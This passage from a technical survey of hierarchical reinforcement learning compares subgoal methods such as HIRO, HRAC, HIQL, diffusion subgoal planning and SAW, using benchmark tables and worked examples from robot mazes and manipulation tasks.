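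Distance here is the expected number of steps under the best possible policy, much as in Kaelbling's work, so two places on either side of a wall can be far apart. The k-step adjacent region of a state consists of all subgoals within a distance of k, where k is the number of steps between the manager's decisions.

Zhang and colleagues proved that restricting a manager to subgoals within k steps of the current state doesn't rule out the best plan if the environment is deterministic, every state can be reached from every other, and the worker is optimal. If the manager sets a more distant subgoal, the worker follows a shortest route towards it for k steps. The state it reaches lies on that route, so the manager could have chosen that state as the subgoal and produced the same k actions. In a long corridor with k = 3, a robot in square 1 takes the same three steps whether the subgoal is square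 50 or square 4.

The proof also treats a subgoal as a command, since it counts two subgoals as equivalent when they produce the same actions. But the worker also reaches the nearer of the two, so restricting the manager to such subgoals makes it more reasonable to read them as states on the way to the task's goal.

In practice HRAC adds a penalty to the manager's objective:

η · max(d/k − 1, 0)

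Here d is the estimated distance to the subgoal and η sets the strength of the penalty. With k = 10, a subgoal 8 steps away has no penalty and one 25 steps away has a penalty of 1.5η. To estimate d, HRAC records which pairs of states have occurred within k steps of each other in past episodes, then trains a network to place those pairs close together and other pairs further apart. The network only has to distinguish subgoals within k steps from those further away, which is much easier than learning exact distances.

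HRAC learned faster than HIRO and reached better final results on tasks including ant mazes and a grid world where the agent must fetch a key to open a chest. A later paper, *Adjacency constraint for efficient hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2021), plotted both systems' subgoals in Ant Maze. HIRO's manager proposed many more unreachable subgoals, including positions inside walls, as one would expect if it uses subgoals as commands.

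### Choosing subgoals with predictable results

A reachable subgoal can still be a poor choice. *S3* (Srivastava and Jerath, 2026), short for "stable subgoal selection", gives the example of a manager choosing between a narrow doorway, which the worker sometimes fails to get through, and a nearby junction, which it always reaches. S3 adds an incentive for the manager to prefer the junction.

The system trains a network to predict where the worker will be c steps after receiving a subgoal. The prediction is a mixture of several bell curves, so it can represent distinct outcomes, such as getting through the doorway or getting stuck, without averaging them into one. The more spread out the prediction, the lower the potential Φ, which equals −β times the total variance, with β setting the strength of the incentive. The manager's extra reward is

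γΦ(next state and subgoal) − Φ(current state and subgoal)

Almost all of these terms cancel when they are summed with discounting over an episode. This is the usual argument that such a reward can guide learning without changing which policy is best.

Srivastava and Jerath built S3 on top of HRAC and compared the success rates after five million steps, averaged over five runs:

| Task | S3 | HIRO | HRAC |
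|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Fall | 37.4% | 5.9% | 0% |
| Ant Push | 18.6% | 13.4% | 18.0% |
| Ant Maze | 82.7% | 79.0% | 83.2% |

S3 has a clear advantage only on Fall, where a slightly misjudged push can ruin the attempt. The three methods are about equal in the maze, which has no such traps. On Push, the differences are too small to interpret because results varied widely between runs. HRAC's standard error there is 18.0 points, the same as its mean, which is possible with five runs only if one succeeded about 90% of the time and the other four never did. HIRO's result on Fall has the same pattern.

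In Push, Srivastava and Jerath also plotted where the worker ended up during training. Early on, it often entered an area from which a push would jam the block permanently. By five million steps, it mostly avoided that area. S3 directly rewards the manager for predictable outcomes, so this caution may not be instrumental, even though it looks like the manager is learning to protect its chances of finishing the task.

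### When two levels of learning converge

None of the methods described so far comes with a proof that the manager and worker will converge when they learn together. Manenti and Iannelli (2025), in *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, proved convergence for a simple system in which both levels use Q-learning with tables. The manager's table gives the value of each subgoal in each state, and the worker's gives the value of each action for each combination of state, subgoal and number of steps since the manager's last decision.

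The main condition is that the manager learns more and more slowly relative to the worker. If α is the worker's learning rate and β the manager's, the ratio β/α must shrink towards zero. The worker then has time to adapt fully to the manager's current choices, as if they were fixed, and the manager always learns alongside a worker that is close to its best. Under this condition and several technical ones, both tables converge.

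At convergence, neither level can earn more of its own reward by changing its policy alone, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. They also form a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader (the manager) makes the best choice for its own reward given how a follower (the worker) will respond. However, if the worker is rewarded only for reaching subgoals, the pair may still earn less task reward than the best flat policy.

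In a small grid world, the hierarchy eventually earned as much reward as ordinary Q-learning. Training sped up when the manager learned faster, but only to a point, and a manager that learned too fast could keep the system from finding the best policy. Giving the worker some task reward also sped up learning, as it had in FuN.

The theorem doesn't cover HIRO, because it requires finite sets of states and subgoals and data from the current policies, whereas HIRO uses neural networks, continuous positions and old data. If old data were allowed, the proof would have to account for a bias that doesn't average out, which HIRO's correction was designed to reduce. The result does suggest that a manager should learn more slowly than its worker, and HIRO already updates its manager once for every ten worker updates.

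### Valuing the subgoal that the manager chose

Liu and Jing point out a side effect of HIRO's correction. When it changes a label from 4 to 1.5, the record trains the manager's estimate for subgoal 1.5. The manager still needs an estimate for 4, the subgoal it chose, but the record no longer trains that estimate directly. In 16 agents that Liu and Jing trained with this kind of correction, only 27.9% of the relabelled training inputs kept the original subgoal.

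Their alternative, Hierarchical Time-Aware Bootstrapping (HTB), also learns values within the interval between two of the manager's decisions. Let t be the number of steps left until the next decision. For t > 1, the value of taking action a while pursuing subgoal g is

Q_t(s, g, a) = expected value of [ r + V_{t−1}(s′, h(s, g, s′)) ]

where r is the task reward and V_{t−1} is the value of continuing with the same subgoal for the remaining t − 1 steps. When t = 1, the manager is about to choose again, so the second term becomes γ times the value of its next choice.

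Including the action removes the non-stationarity from the recorded step. An action of +1 from position 0 leads to position 1 whatever the subgoal was and whichever worker chose the action. The same record can therefore help evaluate any subgoal, including the original subgoal of 4. To find the value of that subgoal under the current worker, HTB looks up the value of +2, the action this worker would take.

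The old record contains only +1, so the estimate for +2 has to come from other records or from the network's ability to generalise. HTB helps by splitting each estimate into a part shared by all actions and a correction for the particular action, so that experience with one action also improves the estimates for others. It combines these one-step updates with longer ones, which get 95% of the weight. The longer updates add up the recorded rewards until the manager's next decision and still use HIRO-style relabelling.

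On Ant Fall, HTB succeeded 32.8% of the time after ten million steps, compared with 9.6% for Liu and Jing's own implementation of HIRO. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from 9 to 39 percentage points, so the gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain with only five runs. Removing the one-step updates lowered HTB's success rate by about 19 points. On Ant Push, HTB succeeded 14.0% of the time and HIRO 0%, and the interval for the difference includes zero.

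The experiments also cast doubt on whether relabelling helps in general. HTB did somewhat better with it on Fall (32.8% against 24.4%), but on one reaching task with sparse rewards, turning it off raised success from 32% to 96%. Of the 64 combinations of settings on the reaching tasks, 60 did better without it. Nachum and colleagues had already found that HIRO could do quite well without its correction on the easier tasks.

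### Why the newer HIRO baselines are so low

Liu and Jing's 9.6% for HIRO on Ant Fall is far below the 66% from 2018, and Srivastava and Jerath's figure is lower still:

| Source of the HIRO result | Training steps | Runs | Maze | Push | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nachum and colleagues | 10 million | 10 | 99% | 92% | 66% |
| Srivastava and Jerath | 5 million | 5 | 79% | 13.4% | 5.9% |
| Liu and Jing | 10 million | 5 | not comparable | 0% | 9.6% |

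Part of the gap arises because the 2018 figures are for the best policy found at any time during training, while Liu and Jing tested the policy at exactly ten million steps. Nachum and colleagues tested each run every 50,000 steps, or 200 times in all, with 50 episodes per test. If a policy's true success rate stayed at 9.6% throughout, the best of 200 such tests would still come out at a little over 20% by luck alone. Real changes in performance during training could raise the best result further.

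Liu and Jing used their own PyTorch version of HIRO, which they say is not an exact reproduction. They set the worker's discount factor to 0.95 instead of the original 0.99, so their worker gives less weight to distances more than a few steps ahead. Srivastava and Jerath trained for half as long, which may hurt performance especially on Fall and Push, where the ant has to discover a detour before it can succeed.

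Neither comparison isolates the effect of each difference. Choosing the best policy seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, because all five of Liu and Jing's runs on Push ended at 0%, while the 2018 average was 92%. HIRO's results on Push and Fall may be sensitive to implementation details. Its result on Maze held up much better in Srivastava and Jerath's tests.

Liu and Jing's comparison is still informative about HTB, since they ran both methods with the same code, number of steps and random seeds. But HTB's 32.8% is about half of what HIRO's developers reported in 2018, so HTB improved on the baseline in their own runs but did not set a new best result for the task.

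## Subgoals learned from recorded data: HIQL and the methods that followed

HIRO's ant needed millions of steps of practice. Offline goal-conditioned learning instead uses only trajectories recorded from some other controller. These trajectories contain no rewards, so the training procedure relabels them with goals and computes rewards, usually 0 at the goal and −1 everywhere else. Without discounting, a state's optimal value is then minus the fewest steps needed to reach the goal.

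An agent that trains by acting in its environment will eventually try an action it overrates and use the result to correct its estimate. An offline agent can't make this correction during training, so errors in its value estimates matter more.

### One value function and two policies

Park, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *HIQL*, introduced the method that most later work on offline subgoals builds on or competes with. The name stands for "hierarchical implicit Q-learning". Training has three stages:

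1. Train a value network V(s, g) on pairs of successive states. The loss is the one used in GCIVL, which moves each estimate towards the best recorded outcome.
2. Train the manager. Take a recorded state s_t, the state s_{t+k} that came k steps later, and a goal g. Make the manager more likely to output s_{t+k} as its subgoal, with weight exp(β[V(s_{t+k}, g) − V(s_t, g)]).
3. Train the worker. Make it more likely to take the recorded action a_t when its subgoal is s_{t+k}, with weight exp(β[V(s_{t+1}, s_{t+k}) − V(s_t, s_{t+k})]).

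Both policies learn to imitate the recordings, with more weight on moves that brought the recorded agent closer to the goal or subgoal. Suppose β is 1 and two recordings start from the same state. After k steps, the first agent is 3 steps closer to the goal and the second is 1 step closer. The weights are e³ and e¹, so the state the first agent reached counts about 7.4 times as much in the manager's training.

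HIQL's worker never collects data, so HIQL avoids HIRO's problem of old records that no longer match the current worker. The manager learns from states that the recorded agent reached, but HIQL, like HAC, assumes that the worker will be able to reach them too.

HIQL's manager outputs φ(s_{t+k}), a compact code taken from a middle layer of the value network, because predicting a whole future state would be hard when states are images. In tests with low-dimensional states, the code improved scores on robot-arm kitchen tasks, from 37 to 68 on one dataset, but made little difference in most mazes.

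Only the worker has to be trained on data that includes the recorded agent's actions. Park and colleagues tested this by removing the actions from three quarters of the trajectories. Success stayed at about 88% in a large ant maze but fell from 53% to 38% in an even larger one. So a manager could in principle learn mostly from video.

HIQL's subgoals come closer to being instrumental than HIRO's. The manager learns to prefer a state because the value network rates it as closer to the final goal, and a different goal can produce a different subgoal. But training builds this preference into the manager's weights, and the manager doesn't calculate the benefit when it acts. The preference is also only as good as the value estimates used to train it.

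### Noise in the value of a distant goal

Adding a manager helps HIQL even though both policies use the same value function. Park and colleagues explain why with the example of a robot in a corridor. Suppose the robot is in square 0 and the goal is square 49. A step right leaves 48 steps to go and a step left leaves 50, so the correct values are −48 and −50. If errors grow in proportion to distance and are typically 10%, each estimate is off by about 5, although the correct values differ by only 2. Suppose the network underestimates the value on the right by 3 and overestimates the value on the left by 2. The estimates are then −51 and −48, and the robot steps left.

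If the worker's subgoal is square 7, the correct values for the two neighbouring squares are −6 and −8. The same percentage errors change them to about −6.4 and −7.7, so the robot steps right.

The manager still has to estimate the distance to square 49, but its options are further apart. Square 7 is 42 steps from the goal and square −7 is 56 steps away. These distances differ by 14 steps instead of 2, while the estimation errors are about the same size as before.

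If the errors follow independent bell curves, the probability that a flat policy steps the wrong way is

Φ( −√2 / (σ√(T² + 1)) )

where T is the distance to the goal, σ is the relative size of the errors and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With T = 49 and σ = 0.1, this is 39%. The manager's probability of error has T/k in place of T, and the worker's has k. With k = 7, each is 2.3%, and together they send the robot the wrong way 4.4% of the time.

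The assumption of independent errors favours the hierarchy. A real network tends to make similar errors for neighbouring squares, and rating both 3 too low doesn't change their order. Park and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also compared the two approaches in video-game mazes that the agent had not seen in training. For distant goals, HIQL chose the correct action 60% of the time and a comparable flat policy 48%. Over all goals the gap was smaller, at 68% against 60%.

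A manager reduces the noise problem but doesn't remove it. If the goal is 490 squares away and subgoals stay 7 squares apart, the same formula gives the manager a 42% chance of choosing the wrong direction. Even with the best spacing, about 22 squares, the robot steps the wrong way 39% of the time.

### HIQL's scores on OGBench

HIQL did well in its first tests. On one dataset for the large ant maze from an older benchmark, it succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 51% for the flat method. A manager and worker that only imitated the recordings, with no value function, reached 64%, so part of the gain came from the two levels alone.

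*OGBench* provided a harder and more varied test. In its mazes, the agent controls a point, a four-legged ant or a humanoid. In other tasks, the ant pushes a ball, or a robot arm stacks cubes, presses buttons in a puzzle, or operates drawers, windows and locks. Each task has five fixed start-goal pairs, and the score is the average success rate. In the results below, the maze agents learned from recordings of long journeys, except where the task is labelled "short recordings".

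The table compares HIQL with the best of five flat methods on each task, using the scores listed by Ke, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*:

| Task | HIQL | Best flat method |
|---|---|---|
| Point, giant maze | 46% | 68% |
| Ant, giant maze | 65% | 16% |
| Ant, giant maze, short recordings | 2% | 0% |
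| Humanoid, giant maze | 12% | 3% |
| Ant pushing a ball, open arena | 58% | 50% |
| One cube | 15% | 68% |
| Two cubes | 6% | 40% |
| Drawer, window and locks | 38% | 51% |

HIQL had a clear advantage when a legged robot had to cover a long distance, but it was much worse than a flat method at placing cubes. This may be because its worker receives the subgoal but not the final goal, so it cannot detect when the manager sets a slightly wrong position for the cube.

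### Chain-of-Goals: several subgoals, farthest first

Choi, Lee and Seo (2026), in *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, replaced the manager and worker with a single network. It receives the current state and the final goal, and generates a chain of subgoals, starting with the one farthest from the agent and basing each new subgoal on the earlier ones. It then outputs an action based on the whole chain and the final goal, so a bad subgoal does not necessarily mislead the agent completely.

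The training targets are states at regular intervals along a recording. Their weights come from HIQL's formula, so a good subgoal is again one with a high value. When Choi and colleagues decoded three subgoals in a giant maze, all three lay on or near the best path.

The method raised success from 65% to 78% in the giant ant maze. On a "noisy" dataset, recorded with more random arm actions, it raised success from 41% to 97% with one cube and from 2% to 42% with three.

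The length of the chain explains little of the improvement with cubes. The agent did best with one subgoal on the two-cube task and on the task with drawers and locks, and did worse as the chain got longer. In the giant ant maze it did best with two. The network design mattered much more than the length. Choi and colleagues used a simpler network that mixes its inputs in fixed positions, rather than a Transformer, the usual choice for generating sequences and the design behind most language models. When a Transformer generated the same kind of chain, success fell to 19% with one cube and 2% with three, which is no better than HIQL. The advantage therefore depends on the particular network as well as on using a chain.

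### Diffusion Subgoal Planning: subgoals typical of the data

Both HIQL and Chain-of-Goals rely on value estimates for the final goal, which are least accurate when the goal is far away. Zhang points out that errors in such estimates can limit the quality of the subgoals. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) removes value estimates from the manager. Its manager is a generative model, similar to those that produce images. It starts from random numbers and adjusts them in small steps until they resemble a state that might appear k steps later in the recordings.

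During training, the procedure sometimes hides the goal, so the same network learns two distributions. One covers the states that usually follow the current state s, and the other covers those that usually follow it when the recorded agent later reaches g. At each generation step, the system combines the two predicted movements:

v = v(without goal) + ω[ v(with goal) − v(without goal) ]

Setting ω to 1 reproduces the second distribution. A larger ω exaggerates the effect of the goal. In terms of probabilities, the system ideally chooses subgoal w in proportion to

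p(w|s) · [ p(w|s, g) / p(w|s) ]^ω

Suppose that recorded agents turned left at a junction 80% of the time and right 20%, but of those that later reached g, 40% had turned left and 60% right. Dividing the second share by the first gives a ratio of 0.5 for left and 3 for right. With ω = 1, the manager chooses right 60% of the time. With ω = 3, the weights are 0.8 × 0.5³ = 0.1 for left and 0.2 × 3³ = 5.4 for right, so it chooses right 98% of the time.

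Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the ratio equals the value of choosing w divided by the average value of the available choices. Both values describe the recorded agents' behaviour, not the best possible behaviour, so a route can score well because those agents usually succeeded after taking it, even if a better route exists. The worker still learns from a value function, as in HIQL.

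Zhang and colleagues also measured how often the worker could reach the manager's subgoals in the giant ant maze:

| Guidance strength ω | Valid subgoals that the worker reached | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 46% |
| 3 | 62% | 69% |
| 5 | 52% | 56% |
| 10 | 41% | 27% |

The subgoals that were easiest to reach were not the most useful. Some guidance towards the final goal helped overall, even though the worker failed a little more often. With too much guidance, the manager proposed states unlike any in the data, including invalid ones.

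### Coarse-to-fine refinement: subgoals within reach

HIQL's manager always looks the same number of steps ahead, whether the goal is around the corner or across the maze. The system that Ke and colleagues built, called CFHRL, changes the distance to suit the goal. It turns HIQL's kind of value estimate into a reachability cost, D(s, g) = −V(s, g), and follows a simple procedure:

1. Start with the final goal as the target.
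2. If the cost of reaching the target is below a fixed threshold, stop and pass the target on for execution.
3. Otherwise, replace the target with an intermediate state proposed by the planner, and return to the second step.

The planner, which is part of the manager, learns from sets of 16 recorded states. For each candidate x, the training procedure calculates

max{ D(s, x), D(x, g) }

and gives more weight to candidates with a lower cost. In the 49-step corridor, square 7 costs 42, because that much of the journey remains. Square 40 costs 40, and square 24 costs only 25. The best subgoal is thus about halfway. If the planner keeps halving the distance, the targets are roughly squares 24, 12 and 6, and with a threshold of 7 the process stops there.

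Errors in the value function do less harm here because the first decision is coarse. Square 24 is better than square 7 by 17 steps, so errors of a few steps are unlikely to reverse the choice. Any target that substantially shortens the harder half of the journey will do, so the planner doesn't need an exact midpoint.

The stopping rule made a large difference in the giant point maze, where CFHRL succeeded 82% of the time. Success fell to 69% when Ke and colleagues forced it to refine the target exactly once, and to 17% with exactly three refinements. Picking subgoals at random from the recordings produced no successes. The full system averaged 1.6 refinements, so its advantage over HIQL came from fairly shallow plans.

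### How much the new subgoals helped

Each cell gives the success rate of the new method, followed in brackets by HIQL's rate in the same comparison. Zhang and colleagues reran HIQL and got lower scores on some tasks, so the improvements over HIQL within a column are more reliable than comparisons between columns.

| Task | Chain-of-Goals | Diffusion Subgoal Planning | CFHRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, giant maze | 79% (46%) | 43% (5%) | 82% (46%) |
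| Ant, giant maze | 78% (65%) | 69% (58%) | 68% (65%) |
| Humanoid, giant maze | not reported | 66% (5%) | 42% (12%) |
| Ant pushing a ball, open arena | not reported | 77% (61%) | 58% (58%) |
| One cube, standard recordings | not reported | 41% (12%) | 23% (15%) |
| Two cubes, standard recordings | not reported | 31% (4%) | 4% (6%) |
| Drawer, window and locks | 78% (38%) | 63% (37%) | 62% (38%) |

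All three methods improved substantially on HIQL in the task with drawers and locks, where the arm must complete up to eight steps in the right order. They improved less in the giant ant maze, where CFHRL's gain was within the normal variation between runs.

Improving the value estimates can work as well as removing them. OTA, a 2025 method, trains the manager's value function over several steps at a time, so information about a distant goal passes through fewer estimates. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, OTA reached 81% in the giant humanoid maze, compared with 66% for their diffusion method. OTA also did better in the giant point maze, but far worse on the cube tasks.

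CFHRL's most striking improvement over HIQL is also smaller when measured against a flat method. In the giant point maze with short recordings, CFHRL reached 57% and HIQL 0%, but quasimetric learning had already reached 50% without a manager.

None of the three methods ensures that the worker can follow a sensible route to the subgoal. *PathBridger* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) addresses this by generating a path of states to the subgoal and then converting it into a short series of actions.

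### Tasks that remain unsolved

Mazes alone are no longer the main obstacle. Kang and colleagues' agent, which has a better value network, usually succeeded in the largest mazes, although CFHRL failed completely in the giant ant and humanoid mazes when trained on short recordings. Pushing a ball is harder when the ant must also navigate a maze. On that task, CFHRL succeeded 16% of the time, the diffusion method 15% and OTA 17%.

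More data has solved some of the button puzzles. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) reports a 100% success rate on a puzzle with 20 buttons, using a billion recorded steps and a flat policy. Cubes have been harder. The best method in the paper's comparison, which uses a hierarchy, succeeded 74% of the time with four cubes but only 15% with eight, even though it had ten times as much data for eight.

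Agents have similar difficulty with sequences of tasks on CALVIN, a separate robot-arm benchmark. In 2023, HIQL completed an average of about two of its four subtasks. In Jeon and Lee's tests, the best agent completed all four in only 8% of attempts, and the best agent with a manager in 3%.

Long distances alone can't explain these failures, because the cube tasks take fewer steps than crossing the giant humanoid maze, where Jeon and Lee's agent succeeded 93% of the time. Ke and colleagues suggest that waypoints are a poor way to break up tasks that depend on precise contact between the gripper and an object. A robot in a maze can usually miss a waypoint slightly and carry on, but a gripper that misses a cube by the same margin may not pick it up.

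## Experiments on what subgoals gain and cost

A flat policy made almost no progress on the ant tasks that HIRO solved, although the best flat policy for such a task is at least as good as any hierarchy. The manager must therefore make learning easier. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, tested four explanations of how it does so:

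| | Each decision lasts many steps | Each decision is about something meaningful |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Temporally extended training: episodes look shorter to the manager, so rewards reach early decisions faster | Semantic training: the value of moving two units north is easier to learn than the value of a set of joint forces |
| Exploration | Temporally extended exploration: a random choice affects many steps in a row | Semantic exploration: trying random destinations is more useful than trying random joint forces |

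Holding a random choice for many steps helps a robot get farther from its start. If a robot on a line picks left or right at random at each of 100 steps, its typical distance from the start (the standard deviation) is 10 steps. If it keeps each choice for ten steps, the typical distance after 100 steps is about 32.

The four test tasks, Ant Maze, Ant Push, Ant Block and Ant Block Maze, all used the simulated ant. In the last two, the ant had to push a small block to a target. The researchers restricted subgoals to changes in the ant's horizontal position, so the manager didn't have to learn what a useful subgoal looks like.

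### Separating training from exploration

HIRO's ten-step interval sets both how long the ant follows each subgoal while collecting experience and how many steps each of the manager's training records covers. Nachum and colleagues varied these two lengths separately.

A training horizon of one step did badly on Ant Maze and Ant Push. Any longer horizon was enough, with no clear sign that extending it further helped. The exploration horizon made no difference on Ant Maze, but longer ones tended to help on the other three tasks. Even when the manager changed the subgoal at every step, the hierarchical agent often made some progress, unlike the flat agent, so the length of the manager's decisions could not explain the whole gap between the two agents.

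The next experiment added a "shadow" agent, a flat policy that had no subgoals and learned values for joint forces directly. Both agents acted in the environment and kept their own replay buffers. The hierarchy trained as usual, while the shadow agent drew 70% of its training data from its own buffer and 30% from the hierarchy's. If the manager helps mainly by finding good experience, the shadow agent should do well. If values are easier to learn for subgoals than for joint forces, the hierarchy should still perform better.

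The shadow agent could also use multi-step rewards. An ordinary Q-learning target adds one recorded reward to an estimate of later rewards. A three-step target adds three recorded rewards to such an estimate, so a reward affects the estimates for earlier states three times as fast. The manager gets this benefit automatically because each of its records covers several steps.

With three-step rewards, the shadow agent performed about as well as the hierarchy on three tasks and slightly worse on Ant Maze. A flat agent with multi-step rewards but only its own experience still made almost no progress, because it lacked good experience, not because it needed a manager to learn from such experience.

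### Exploring without a manager

The shadow agent still depended on a hierarchy to collect some of its data, so the researchers designed two ways for flat agents to explore without one.

Explore & Exploit trains one flat policy on the task reward and another to reach positions. A random process picks these positions, so no part of the system learns which positions are useful. Every few steps, the system picks either the task policy, with probability 0.8, or the position policy, with probability 0.2, to act next. Both policies learn from the same replay buffer.

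Switching Ensemble trains five flat policies on the task reward and picks one at random every few steps. It has no goals at all.

Explore & Exploit matched the hierarchy on every task except Ant Block Maze, and Switching Ensemble matched it on every task except Ant Push. Holding each choice for several steps was almost always better than switching at every step. Nachum and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of hierarchy on these tasks comes from exploration. They also conclude that training over longer periods helps only because it uses multi-step rewards, and that training on meaningful actions has a negligible effect.

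The success of Explore & Exploit also bears on whether HIRO's subgoals are instrumental. Random positions are not chosen because they are expected to help with the task, yet heading for them gave much of the benefit of the manager's subgoals. An agent can therefore benefit from having subgoals even when those subgoals are not steps towards its goal.

The evidence is limited, since neither flat method matched the hierarchy on all four tasks and each result averages only five runs. Explore & Exploit also had the advantage of a ready-made space of positions to explore. Nachum and colleagues note that they tested only a few kinds of hierarchy, all with decisions of fixed length, and did not test whether subgoals help an agent transfer its learning to new tasks. In an additional experiment, both HIRO and Explore & Exploit did much worse when the separate networks for reaching positions and solving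 the task were merged into one, so some of the benefit of a hierarchy may come simply from having two networks.

### Evidence from NetHack

*Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion in NetHack, a dungeon game that can take tens of thousands of turns to win. Its manager sets weights on five rewards instead of choosing target states. The rewards are for revealing new parts of the map, returning to an earlier level, improving armour, eating and gaining experience points. The worker maximises the weighted sum, while the manager is rewarded only for revealing new parts of the map.

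After 40 billion steps, this system did better than flat agents and an earlier hierarchy. If the advantage came from long-term planning, the manager should need a discount factor close to 1, but in shorter runs, changing its discount factor had little effect. A manager with a discount factor near 0.99 beat a flat agent with 0.9995, even though a factor of 0.99 gives almost no weight to rewards 1,000 steps away. Matthews and colleagues suggest that better exploration explains the advantage, though they argue this partly by eliminating other explanations.

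Adding the rewards for food, armour and experience generally improved the system's score for revealing the map. Starvation is a common cause of death in NetHack, so eating is useful to this manager as a means to that goal. But the researchers chose the five rewards, so the manager did not have to discover that food might matter.

Better exploration bonuses may not always replace a manager. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025), flat agents got stuck in poor strategies on tasks where rewards were hard to trace back to decisions, even with extra rewards based on prior knowledge. A hierarchy trained on the task reward alone did no better. The best agent had both a hierarchy and useful rewards for its skills.

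### Training a flat policy with subgoals

HIQL learns offline and never explores, so exploration can't explain why it does better than flat methods. Multi-step rewards can't explain it either, because HIQL trains its value function one step at a time. In *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, Zhou and Kao (2025) proposed another explanation and used it to train a flat policy.

The first experiment tested the explanation from HIQL's developers that value estimates are too noisy to rank single actions when the goal is far away. In it, a flat policy learned from recorded actions, each judged by whether it brought the agent closer to a subgoal set by HIQL's manager instead of the distant goal. In a large ant maze, this policy succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 16% for an ordinary flat policy and 90% for a version of HIQL. Less noisy comparisons therefore closed only about half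 the gap between the ordinary flat policy and HIQL.

The rest seemed to come from the choice of training examples. Suppose a recorded robot wanders from A to B and then to C. Its first steps are probably a good way to reach wherever it is ten steps later, but they may be a poor way to reach C. Recordings thus contain many good actions for nearby goals and few for distant ones. HIQL's worker trains only on nearby goals that the recorded agent reached, whereas the test policy had trained on subgoals the manager generated.

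Zhou and Kao's method, Subgoal Advantage-Weighted Policy Bootstrapping (SAW), keeps this benefit without a manager:

1. Train a value function V(s, g) in the same way as HIQL.
2. Train a worker to reach states that appear a fixed number of steps later in the recordings (25 in mazes and 10 in robot-arm tasks).
3. Train a flat policy that receives only the current state and the final goal. For each recorded state s, take the state w that came k steps later, and make the flat policy act more like the worker would if its subgoal were w.

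The third step gives more weight to states that are closer to the final goal. The full objective is to maximise the average of

e^(αA(s, a, g)) · log π(a|s, g) − e^(βA(s, w, g)) · KL( π(·|s, g) ‖ π_worker(·|s, w) )

The first term trains the flat policy to imitate recorded actions, with more weight on those that brought the agent closer to the goal. In the second term, KL measures how much the flat policy's action probabilities differ from the worker's, and is 0 if they are the same. A(s, w, g) is V(w, g) − V(s, g), the progress made by reaching w. The settings α and β control how strongly progress affects the weights.

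The weight on each subgoal has the same form as the one HIQL uses to train its manager, so the flat policy learns mostly from the actions the worker would take to reach subgoals closer to the goal. After training, the flat policy acts without the worker.

The table compares SAW with HIQL on OGBench, with averages over eight runs, or four for tasks with images:

| Task | SAW (flat) | HIQL (with a manager) |
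|---|---|---|
| Point, giant maze | 68% | 46% |
| Ant, large maze | 90% | 91% |
| Ant, giant maze | 73% | 65% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 46% | 49% |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 35% | 12% |
| One cube | 72% | 15% |
| Two cubes | 40% | 6% |
| Three cubes | 4% | 3% |
| Drawer, window and locks | 63% | 38% |
| Ant, large maze, from images | 82% | 53% |
| Drawer, window and locks, from images | 47% | 49% |

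SAW matched or beat HIQL on almost every task, but its 72% with one cube overstates its advantage because Zhou and Kao adjusted the value training for that task. With standard settings, SAW scored 32%. In the giant point maze and on the tasks with one and two cubes, SAW did about as well as the best ordinary flat methods, so training with subgoals may add little there. SAW's advantage over flat methods was clearest with legged robots in giant mazes.

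HIQL has difficulty partly because it must generate subgoals while it acts. In the giant mazes, it failed when its manager had to predict complete states instead of compact codes. But the codes leave out information, and SAW's performance fell when Zhou and Kao gave its worker the same codes. SAW avoids this compromise by taking its subgoals directly from the recordings.

These results show that a flat policy can keep much of the benefit of subgoals without receiving any at run time. Managers may still be useful, though, because two later methods that have them, the diffusion method and OTA, succeeded about twice as often as SAW in the giant humanoid maze. SAW also depends on how well the recorded agent moved. If that agent took 25 steps to reach a place only ten steps away, SAW doesn't train on the more distant subgoals that a good worker could reach in 25 steps. A manager that can generate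 new subgoals may do better with such data.

Engineers also have no subgoal to inspect in a flat policy. SAW trains the policy to act as if it were heading for a useful waypoint, but the system does not have to output that waypoint. A system without explicit subgoals may therefore still behave as though it had them. Skills can also emerge in flat agents trained without subgoals.

Managers can still help considerably when they have knowledge the worker lacks. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) compared a robot policy acting alone with the same kind of policy directed by a planner, a model that takes images and text as input. In five trials on a physical robot, the best hierarchy placed 12 of 15 pieces of fruit correctly, a simpler hierarchy placed 9, and the policy acting alone placed 3. The best hierarchy also had a separate detector that checked whether each attempt had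 succeeded, so its advantage did not come from subgoals alone.

### The cost of keeping to a subgoal

Holding a subgoal for several steps helps an agent explore, but the situation can change before those steps are over. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, measured the cost of continuing anyway. ("Semi-Markov" refers to decisions that can last more than one step.)

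In their example, a robot must get from the bottom of a grid to the top left corner, and a large obstacle leaves only a corridor on each side. The left route takes four steps left and then eight steps up. The manager always picks a subgoal five steps away, so the first subgoal on this route is the square just above the bottom left corner.

When the robot reaches that bottom corner, there is a 50% chance that a jump carries it two squares up, past its subgoal, without using any steps. A robot that must finish each subgoal then steps back down to the square it missed and heads up again, so it needs 12 steps, the same as without the jump. If the manager can choose again at every step, it picks a new subgoal further up and the robot finishes in 10. Averaged over both outcomes, choosing again takes 11 steps instead of 12.

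The committed robot fails Bostrom's test for an instrumental subgoal because the robot keeps pursuing the subgoal after the subgoal has stopped helping, even though there was a good reason for its manager to choose it.

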